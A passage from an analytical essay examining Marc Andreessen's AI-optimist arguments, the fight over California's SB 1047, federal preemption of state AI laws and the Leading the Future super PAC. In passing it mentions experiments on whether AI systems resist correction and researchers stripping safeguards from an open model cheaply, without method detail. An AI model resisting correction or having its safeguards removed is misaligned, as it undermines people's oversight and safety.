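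Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* makes a similar complaint, joking that Andreessen's sentence about AI not wanting anything could win a prize for packing in questionable assumptions. Point Nine is a venture capital firm, so technology investors do not all share Andreessen's view. Jacobs adds that Andreessen's essay contradicts itself by treating AI as infinitely compassionate when it describes the benefits and as only code when it turns to the dangers. Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" describes how an AI tutor behaves and implies no feelings, but then "dangerous" can describe behaviour too.

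Andreessen also objects that the fear is unscientific. He asks what would falsify it and how anyone would know that the danger zone was near. These are fair questions, and replying only that Andreessen cannot prove AI safe does not answer them. They apply equally to the forecast that AI will save the world. Parts of both forecasts can be tested, for example by checking whether AI systems resist correction in experiments.

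He then questions his opponents' motives, which he says he normally wouldn't do. He suggests that some people who build AI exaggerate its dangers to seem important, as John von Neumann thought Robert Oppenheimer did in confessing guilt over the atomic bomb. Others, he says, work as AI safety experts and are "paid to be doomers". He likens the rest to a millenarian cult, which expects an apocalypse followed by a new age. Some of them, he writes, call for airstrikes on data centres and even risk nuclear war.

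The reference to airstrikes comes from an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who argued that governments should use force if necessary to uphold an international ban. Jacobs points out that Yudkowsky is far from a typical critic of AI. The comparison with a cult has some basis, since a small community with its own vocabulary and a belief in a coming catastrophe is a likely setting for a local cascade. A cascade would be a reason for outsiders to give little weight to how many members agree, but it would not show that their arguments are wrong. Many of the people who signed the statement in May had never belonged to that community.

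### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains the politics of AI with a model that the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983. Yandle's example was a law against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported it because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers benefited because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. The two groups did not need to meet or like each other.

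Andreessen moves the example to Prohibition in the 1920s. In AI, he says, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in the danger, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. He adds that the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The biggest banks are now larger than they were before the law. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the big banks lobbied against much of the law.

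His suspicion had some basis. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, but a start-up may not. Yandle's model only explains who supports a rule, though, and a rule can be good even if someone profits from it. Andreessen partly accepts this when he writes that bootleggers exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right. He also says that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer.

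Andreessen has a stake as well. AI is central to many of the start-ups he invests in (Guzman, 2023), and his firm has lobbied on AI law. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, calls his essay part of the industry's established strategy of using misleading visions of the future to create hype and extract profits.

Andreessen is not a bootlegger by his own definition, which covers only people who profit from restrictions. But if a think tank salary is a reason to discount someone's warnings about AI, then a stake in AI companies is also a reason to discount someone's reassurances. The model fits a campaign against regulation just as well, with the sincere believers in effective accelerationism as the Baptists and the investors as the bootleggers. Andreessen is also careless about whom he accuses. Jacobs followed his link about people "paid to attack AI" and found a Stanford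 University project that had reported many benefits of AI along with some concerns.

Andreessen comes closest to a defence four months later, in the manifesto, where he cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. Because the public gets the rest, he calls innovation "inherently philanthropic". The estimate is an average over past innovations, so it is no guide to one that might do great harm. An innovator who keeps 2 percent of an enormous sum also still has a strong financial interest.

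### The manifesto

Andreessen (2023) widened the argument from AI to technology as a whole in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October 2023. The text has 5,200 words and about 108 statements, many beginning "We believe", according to a copy of its Wikipedia article (*Techno-Optimist Manifesto*).

Andreessen argues that economic growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, so only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. In his account, markets direct technology to where people need it. He repeats Hayek's case against central planning and borrows Nick Land's name for the combination of technology and markets, the "techno-capital machine". Unlike Verdon and bayeslord, he wants the machine to serve people. He calls it perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and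 hopes for a human population of 50 billion or more.

Much of this is ordinary economics, and the main claim is well supported. Over the past three centuries, technology and trade have made people much richer, healthier and longer-lived. The claims about AI and work are less well supported. Andreessen writes that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Comparative advantage is David Ricardo's principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

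The principle doesn't determine how much the other person will earn. Suppose an AI system does in one hour what takes a person ten, and an hour of computing costs $5. No employer will pay that person more than 50 cents an hour for the same work. Wages would stay higher only if computing were so scarce that its owners preferred to use it for other things, which would raise its price. Yet elsewhere in the manifesto Andreessen hopes to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He also expects the prices of goods to fall towards zero, in which case a tiny wage might be enough to live on, but that differs from his promise of high employment at rising wages.

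In a later section headed "The Enemy", Andreessen says that the enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has worked against technology and life for six decades under names such as "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". His other enemies include bureaucracy, socialism, monopolies and experts who face no consequences for their mistakes. He describes people who hold such ideas as "captured" and sick with resentment, and promises to help them out of their "labyrinth of pain". By treating worry about AI as a symptom, he applies social pressure in the sense of the fourth test for an availability entrepreneur.

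Andreessen's best argument in this section is against the precautionary principle, the idea that society should hold back a technology until someone shows it to be safe. He blames the principle for the decline of nuclear power, which he thinks would have provided almost unlimited clean energy. Coal has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, so caution about reactors probably led to many deaths. Cass Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the principle on similar grounds, because refusing a technology also carries risks. But the same reasoning requires weighing the risks of adopting a technology, which Andreessen does not do in the manifesto.

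Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejects Andreessen's claims that techno-optimism is not a political philosophy and that its followers are not utopians. Meyer is clearly right on the first point, since a text that names socialism and "statism" as enemies is political. The second point is harder to settle, because Andreessen says he believes only in gradual change and in "fallen humanity" but also wants a thousandfold increase in energy use. *Why can't our tech billionaires learn anything new?* replies that optimists of the 1990s also promised that technology would solve environmental problems, and that those problems have got worse for most of the time since then. Andreessen would presumably answer that governments blocked the solution when they stopped building reactors.

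The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen earlier in 2023, published counterarguments to his arguments, and according to the Wikipedia article, Andreessen permanently blocked him on Twitter.

### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

The manifesto's most serious accusation is that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that a death AI could have prevented is "a form of murder". Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war as causes of death that AI could address. He gives no numbers, but the claim can be tested with them.

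Suppose that a year's delay means 10 million people die whom AI would have saved. That is a generous figure, roughly eight times the number who die on the world's roads each year. Suppose also that the delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, and so lowers the chance that it kills all 8.2 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is the same with or without the delay when

$$\Delta p = \frac{10\ \text{million}}{8.2\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.0012$$

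Here $\Delta p$ is the reduction in that chance. The delay therefore saves as many expected lives as it loses if it lowers the risk by about 0.12 percentage points, or one chance in 820. If AI could prevent every death in the world, about 62 million a year, the figure would still be only about 0.76 percentage points.

A year of delay would be worth 10 million lives to someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent, provided it removed little more than a hundredth of that risk. No delay could be worth that many lives to someone who puts the risk at one in 100,000. Andreessen belongs to the second group because he thinks the belief that AI is dangerous rests on a category error. His accusation of murder therefore depends entirely on that earlier argument.

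The calculation favours delay in some ways. It assumes that a delay makes AI safer, but developers might waste the extra year, or a less careful one might use it to catch up. A law in one country may slow only the companies that obey it. AI might also protect people from other catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, and a delay would leave them without that protection for longer. Apart from its effect on deaths, a year's delay would postpone relief from poverty and pain for a very large number of people.

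In other ways the sum favours speed. Extinction would prevent all future generations, and someone who hopes for 50 billion people should mind that more than most. It would also kill children along with the old, so the average death would take away more years of life than one that medicine postpones. The sum also leaves out disasters that kill only some people, and futures in which everyone survives but has lost control. Many rules would delay the benefits by much less than a year. For example, a government could require tests of the most powerful general models without holding up a program that reads X-rays.

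Nobody can measure a change of 0.12 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened, so governments cannot use this calculation to decide what to do. But it does show that a small change in that chance can outweigh a very large number of lives saved, which makes "any deceleration" much too strong.

The word "murder" adds a moral claim to the arithmetic. Murder normally requires an intention to kill. Patients may die because a regulator spends an extra year testing a drug that would have saved them, but few people would call that murder, because untested drugs kill patients too. If causing deaths through a mistaken AI policy were murder, people who rushed AI and caused a disaster would also be guilty.

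### Academic readings

Three academic papers from 2025 criticise the manifesto. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compared it with texts from two rival camps, one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on harms that AI already does to marginalised people. They examined how each text describes the future, its winners and losers, the role of science, and how much choice people have.

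In the manifesto they found a world in which "builders" create progress and regulators obstruct it, where market success amounts to moral legitimacy and optimism is a duty. They also argue that all three camps treat the path of AI as fixed in advance, which makes moderate regulation look pointless. This only partly fits Andreessen's text. He describes an upward spiral that never ends, but he also quotes the physicist David Deutsch's remark that the future is "open, not predetermined", and his list of enemies suggests he thinks progress can be stopped. The comparison is a close reading of three documents, one per camp, so it cannot show what most accelerationists believe.

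Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, tried to make this kind of reading more systematic. He took 14 texts published by leading AI executives and investors between 2017 and 2025 and labelled sentences as supporting or opposing an excessive trust in technology. The scores for each text include the difference between the two totals and the smaller total as a percentage of the larger. A text with 40 points for and 10 against would score 30 and 25 percent, which marks it as fairly one-sided.

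Pérez-Urbina introduces the doctrine with Andreessen's line that more technology can solve every material problem. But he found that the elite as a whole held a broad range of views, which diverged further after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, while enthusiasm generally rose. A common tactic was to admit a risk and then propose more technology as the remedy. Andreessen responds to the fear of misuse this way, though his answer may still be right in some cases. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are rough guides and do not measure anyone's beliefs. He also declines to guess how the texts affected their readers.

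In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, a theoretical paper, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) presents the manifesto as an example of cyberlibertarianism, the belief that technology and free markets bring freedom while democratic governments get in the way. He connects it to venture capital, where investors fund companies that may not make a profit for years, and so need other people to believe in a distant future that nobody can check yet. This is a more careful form of the bootlegger charge, because it explains why an investor might promote a vision and also sincerely believe in it. The paper is less convincing where it groups cyberlibertarians with longtermists. Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future and often worry about extinction, whereas Andreessen lists "existential risk" among his enemies.

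### What he has said since

Andreessen appears to stand by his 2023 arguments. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the manifesto with his co-founder, and introduced it as a challenge to "the prevailing pessimistic narrative". The firm has also reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (a16z, 2023), with a summary that describes fears of existential catastrophe as misplaced.

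Andreessen has put more blame on his own industry for the public's mood. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI and How You Change the World*, from 2023, he already said that technologists have "a responsibility to explain ourselves", and admitted that he did so only occasionally. In a later conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, which Futurism's *Sand Bagged* had covered by May 2026, he said that technology executives had done a terrible job of explaining why AI matters. When Rogan told him to make the case for AI, Andreessen hesitated and began with Isaac Newton's 20-year search for the secret of alchemy. He had made the same comparison in the manifesto, where he called AI "our Philosopher's Stone" because it makes sand think. A better explanation may not reassure people who fear losing their jobs or their lives to AI, because they may already understand the argument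 for it.

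## How did investors carry the argument into law-making?

On 14 December 2023, two months after Andreessen's manifesto appeared, his co-founder Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that their firm would fund political candidates "for the first time" and judge them on technology alone. Horowitz accepted some regulation. He thought good rules had helped the internet grow in the 1990s and bad ones had held back nuclear power. AI should have to obey the law, he wrote, but governments should not regulate "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs are floating-point operations, the calculations that engineers count to measure how much computing went into a model.

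Most of the early money went to cryptocurrency rather than AI. The firm had given nearly $50 million to political committees by July 2024, according to Karpf (2024), in *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, and the largest share went to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

That month the firm gave its politics a name, "Little Tech", which is what Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call start-ups in *The Little Tech Agenda*. They describe bad government policy as the "#1 threat" to start-ups. They argue that a successful company eventually grows large enough to lobby, and then asks for rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In their account, start-ups then stop challenging it, productivity stagnates, and people fight over a fixed amount of wealth. As evidence they cite the slower growth of American productivity since the 1970s, but economists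 disagree about what caused it, and they don't try to separate the effect of regulation from other possible causes.

The essay retells Andreessen's story of Baptists and bootleggers with start-ups as a more sympathetic victim. It also defends investors, listing among its threats a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains that it says would kill both start-ups and the venture capital industry. The firm also owned a stake in OpenAI, so its investments were not limited to small companies. Twelve days after the essay appeared, SiliconANGLE's *Co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz give full support to Trump campaign* (2024) reported that Andreessen and Horowitz were backing Donald Trump for president, and that Horowitz had called him the right choice "for Little Tech".

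### What SB 1047 required

By then the firm was fighting SB 1047, a California bill that Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had introduced in February 2024. The state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) one of these at a cost of more than $10 million. The developer had to protect a covered model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a plan for testing it and managing its risks. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure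 that did $500 million of damage. The state attorney general could sue developers for violations.

A developer had to take reasonable care but did not have to guarantee safety. Courts already apply the same standard when someone sues over an accident.

### The jail claim

Earlier versions of the bill required a developer to certify its compliance under penalty of perjury. On 19 June 2024 the firm published *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, an interview with one of its partners, Midha (2024). The introduction describes the clause fairly, warning that a developer who misrepresented a model's abilities to the regulator "could land" in jail for perjury. Later, when discussing what happens if somebody else misuses a model, Midha says that no rational founder would "risk jail time or financial ruin" to advance AI, without mentioning that the risk of jail came from lying to the regulator.

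The start-up investor Y Combinator then organised a letter against the bill, which over 140 companies signed, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The letter claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) calls this "categorically false" and a scare tactic. Perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so a developer who honestly failed to foresee a harm would not have committed perjury. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees and adds that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges, because it is hard to prove what someone knew.

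The firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, replied on 2 August. In his letter, a16z (2024), he concedes that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury but makes a better argument than the slogan. Under the bill, an executive had to swear to a forecast of the nature and size of the harms a model might reasonably cause. If she left out a remote danger that an engineer had once emailed her about, a prosecutor could use the email after a disaster as evidence that she knew. Her lawyers would therefore tell her to list every danger they could think of, and the document would become useless to the people it was meant to inform. Ramaswamy cites research in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed too much in their financial reports.

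This is a reasonable case for dropping the clause, and Wiener dropped it. Calvin, writing for a group that supported the bill, says in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the amended bill created no new criminal liability. Anyone who lied in a statement of compliance would face only the ordinary law on false documents.

### The other objections

Midha also said developers would have to "prove" that nobody could possibly use their models for harm. The text at that time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. The firm's mistake was serious because the standard Midha described would have been impossible to meet and so would have amounted to a ban.

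Midha argued that a fixed computing threshold would soon cover small companies, because methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Ramaswamy made the same argument in his letter, and compared the threshold with 1990s export controls on supercomputers that would now apply to a phone. But the bill covered a model only if it passed both thresholds, 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million. If that much computing cost $100 million at first and the price then fell tenfold, a model of that size would cost $10 million and the bill would no longer cover it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after three years a company could match a 10<sup>26</sup> model with about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the bill wouldn't cover that model either.

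So over time the bill would have failed to cover increasingly capable models. It would have covered more companies only if more of them spent over $100 million on a model. Ramaswamy said that some start-ups were already raising that much, several of them with his firm's money. Most people would not think of companies that raise that much as Little Tech.

His complaint about fine-tuning was better founded. Until the August amendments, the fine-tuning rule had a computing threshold but no dollar threshold, so cheaper computing would have brought smaller companies under it. Brookings counts this complaint among the misrepresentations, which seems a little harsh, though he exaggerated when he wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law.

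The firm's objection to the shutdown rule also had some merit. Critics said the rule would kill open-source AI (models that anyone can download and change) because developers can't switch off copies on other people's computers. Wiener replied that the rule applied only to models in the developer's control. One part of the bill included that limit but another omitted it, and the legislature fixed the inconsistency in August.

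The amendments did not resolve a deeper worry about open models. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, argued in a letter to Wiener that if the original developer could be liable for what others did with a model, companies would stop releasing models openly, and small firms that build on them would suffer. Wiener's side could answer that developers could already be sued in this way, and that they would be liable only if they had been careless. But researchers had shown that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that it was careless to release a dangerous model with safeguards so easy to remove. The bill would then have discouraged some open releases, which people who feared those models would have counted as a benefit.

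The charge that the bill was a plot by large companies to shut out small ones fits the facts least well, because the large companies mostly lobbied against it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported it, while Google opposed it unless amended and IBM opposed it outright. Anthropic asked for the amendment that weakened it most, which stopped the attorney general from suing over careless practices unless harm had occurred or was imminent. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, did support the bill.

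### Did the claim spread?

The jail claim is a good test case because it was vivid, false in its popular form, and easy to trace. It spread from an investor's website to a letter with more than 140 signatories, many of them presumably companies that Y Combinator had funded. Critics also embellished it, including one quoted by Brookings who wrote that the new regulator could jail developers for "the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". By mid-August, Pirate Wires (2024) listed criminal penalties among the critics' usual complaints. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, published by From the New World, welcomed the removal of the perjury clause but still described the old bill as "arresting researchers for publishing open source models".

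One condition for an informational cascade was clearly present, since few people knew enough to check the claim themselves. Midha himself said that most people had not had a chance to read the bill, and he urged them to. Opponents also used each other's opposition as an argument. OpenAI's letter against the bill, for example, cited the opposition of Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress, according to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's hostile account of the campaign.

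But much of the repetition was organised. The firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. However many people sent it, the letter contained only one person's argument. Nobody seems to have asked the founders who signed Y Combinator's letter why they did so. They may have believed it, trusted the organiser, or wanted to stay on good terms with an investor. The most likely explanation is a local cascade among founders and investors, but this is only an interpretation.

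There is little sign that the claim reached the public. Two polls of about a thousand likely voters in California, taken a month apart, gave opposite results. In August, Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found 28 percent in favour of the bill and 46 percent against. He told respondents that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats", and gave them no argument for the bill. For the September poll, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, wrote the questions with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed the bill. Its *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports 62 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

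Neither poll asked about jail. The 34-point gap in support between them probably reflects their wording much more than anything that happened in between. Most voters seem to have had no firm view, so they answered based on what the pollster had just told them.

The campaign did better among politicians. Votes against the bill in the state Senate rose from 1 in May to 9 at the end of August, when Senator Scott Wiener's office announced its final passage by 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The Assembly had passed the bill by 49 to 15. Brookings thinks false claims also helped bring about some of the amendments, including the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The influence of the false claims is hard to separate from that of the sound objections because the same people made both at the same time.

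### The veto

The venture capitalists' trade association, NVCA (2024), asked Governor Gavin Newsom on 12 September to veto the bill, and he did so on 29 September. His veto message did not mention jail or perjury, which were no longer in the bill.

Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons. The bill's rules depended on a model's size and cost, though smaller models might be just as dangerous, so it could give the public "a false sense of security". The rules did not depend on whether anyone was using the model for something risky. The bill was also not based on enough evidence about what AI systems can do.

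Like Newsom, Midha had attacked the size threshold and wanted the law to concentrate on use. But Midha feared the threshold would catch too many models, while Newsom feared it would catch too few. Newsom's was the better objection, given the arithmetic above. They also disagreed about the danger. Midha had called the safety concerns "largely science fiction", whereas Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. So Newsom gave the investors the veto they wanted while rejecting their main argument in his published reasons. Those may not have been his only reasons, and he did mention that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in his state.

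### Ten years without state laws

In 2025 the industry's allies in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The House narrowly passed a budget bill containing the ban in May. James Steyer, the head of a children's advocacy group, complained in Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* that it would remove state protections without replacing them with federal ones.

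Republicans were divided too. Many Republican governors objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear the ban would fail, and some of his colleagues probably did the same.

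There is a serious case for a single national rule, and it doesn't depend on believing AI is safe. A developer trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily make a separate version for each state. In practice the strictest large state sets the rule for the whole country, though people elsewhere never voted for its legislature. Complying with fifty sets of definitions and deadlines also costs money, even where the states agree on the aim. If compliance costs $200,000 per state, the total is $10 million, which is a much heavier burden for a start-up than for a giant. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons scientists who can judge whether a model would help someone build a bomb, and only it can negotiate with China. People who fear AI most therefore have particular reason to want a federal rule.

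The cost argument is strong for laws on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring software, because those laws affect thousands of small firms, but it is weak for laws that apply only to a few of the richest developers.

The obvious reply is that the 2025 clause contained no national rule. Another is that accelerationists themselves argue against central planning, and fifty states trying different laws would be the kind of experiment that Verdon and bayeslord recommend. A supporter of preemption could answer that an experiment should affect only those who take part in it, and that a strict California law affects everyone. That is a good answer for laws on how companies build models, but a poor one for laws on how schools or landlords may use them.

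Californians gave pollsters different answers depending on the question. Rosenblatt found that they preferred federal to state policy by 51 percent to 25. When AIPI asked what California should do if Congress did not act, 47 percent wanted the state to take the lead and 34 percent wanted only federal rules.

### Sacks and Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist like Andreessen, made the argument from inside the Trump administration after becoming the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay admitting he was both optimistic about AI and afraid of it. Sacks responded on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups.

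Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. He said the company had long preferred a national standard and had supported California's new law, SB 53, only because Congress had not produced one. SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its main requirements. Amodei added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

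The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups. It doesn't fully rebut the charge of self-interest, because a company that already publishes safety plans loses little when the law makes its large rivals publish them too. But Sacks's theory is hard to square with SB 1047, since a company that wanted as much regulation as it could get is unlikely to have asked Wiener to remove the strongest part of his bill. Wiener had also published his outline in September 2023, well before Anthropic took a public position on it.

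### The order and the Utah bill

After the Senate vote, supporters of preemption tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also requested a draft of a federal law that would override state AI laws except on certain subjects, including child safety.

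An order of this kind cannot repeal state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed every federal move towards preemption since then, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports its view that neither a president nor an agency can override these laws. The claim about the president is orthodox constitutional law. An agency can sometimes override state law, but only with power that Congress has given it, and Congress has passed no general law on AI. The order's force therefore lay mostly in the threat of lawsuits and lost money.

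The White House also applied pressure directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House of Representatives and a former Google employee, sponsored a bill that would have required the largest AI developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leadership in a short memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". The bill did not pass that session.

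Fiefia was an awkward target because he belonged to the president's party, his bill asked mainly for disclosure, and half of it concerned child safety, which the administration had promised in the order to leave alone. Legislators could learn from the memo what the administration would think of them if they voted for the bill, but they would find little argument about AI in it. Pressure of this kind drives reputational cascades. It is unknown how many legislators changed their votes because of the memo, since a state legislature can let a bill die for many reasons.

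### What passed anyway

Two large states still legislated. In California, Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047; Wiener had written both bills. SB 53 drew on a report Newsom had commissioned from a group of experts co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had been among the best-known opponents of SB 1047. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act close to California's law, then signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order. The super PAC network Leading the Future had already chosen one of the act's sponsors, Alex Bores, as a target.

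| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Shutdown ability and outside audit | Yes | No | No |
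| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both laws require companies to tell the public what they do about catastrophic risk, but neither bans them from releasing a dangerous model. A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. The investors and their allies failed to prevent state laws, but those that passed are much weaker than the bill they fought in 2024. Legislators might have settled on milder laws anyway, because Newsom and Hochul both wanted them.

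The terms of the dispute in Congress have shifted since 2025. The draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026 would suspend state laws for three years instead of ten. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would, in exchange, require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act goes that far. According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the suspension applies to state laws on the development of AI, so it would presumably cover both of those laws but leave many laws on the use of AI in force.

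The draft is much closer to a real national rule than the 2025 clause was, but it pleased few people. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The administration still aimed to override the states, and EPIC was still contesting its efforts at the end of November 2026. By then the Democrats had won the midterm elections. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard along with tougher oversight of the industry. Investors who have asked for one national rule since 2025 might then get a stricter one than they had in mind.

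## Who pays for Leading the Future, and what does it want?

Leading the Future registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that oversees campaign money, on 15 August 2025, six weeks after the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws. Ten days later, SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025) reported that the group would have $100 million to spend. Its backers were Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale; and Perplexity, an AI search company. Two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, lead Leading the Future.

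In a press release that Fortune (2025) quoted, the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits, along with anyone who supported such policies. Moffatt and Vlasto said "a vast force" wanted to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto said he wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI".

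"Vast" fairly described the number of state legislators writing AI bills, but not the money behind them. None of Leading the Future's opponents seems to have had an election fund of similar size at the time.

The news site NOTUS (2026) calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their AI laws. That description fits the 2025 ban well. The group's leaders have since said their framework would also protect "the safety of users, families, and communities", but that phrase fits almost any law.

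### The Fairshake template

Leading the Future was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Moore (2025) compared the two in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* within a day or so of Leading the Future's launch. The two groups share a strategist, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a running tally of the network's money. They also share a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz.

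*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a method in which an industry raises a very large fund, uses it to punish candidates who want strict rules, and spends generously on friendly candidates in both parties. Fairshake put about $200 million into the 2024 elections, by CNBC's count. Congress then passed a law on stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The money may not have caused the law, because President Trump also wanted the law.

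Much of Leading the Future's influence is supposed to come from the threat of spending. The fund can spend $10 million against one person, whereas $100 million divided equally among the 435 House districts would give each about $230,000, which would rarely decide a race. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a strict AI bill has to consider that she might be the next target, and she may drop the bill without changing her mind about AI, as happens in a reputational cascade. Molly White, the critic of effective accelerationism, says in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that whichever network wins will use its victories "as sort of a threat towards other candidates".

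Few voters care much about cryptocurrency, so a candidate loses little by giving the industry what it wants. AI may be different. Brad Carson, who leads the rival network Public First, told NOTUS that AI is a technology "everyone has a view on". He has an interest in saying so, but if voters reward candidates who want strict rules, those candidates have less reason to fear attack ads.

### The parts of the network

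The main super PAC mostly funds other committees. By the end of April 2026 it had reported no election advertising of its own and had given money to two other super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Their mission statements are almost identical apart from the party. Each group received $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million in the spring. Another $3 million went to American Mission Florida, a state committee that backed the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

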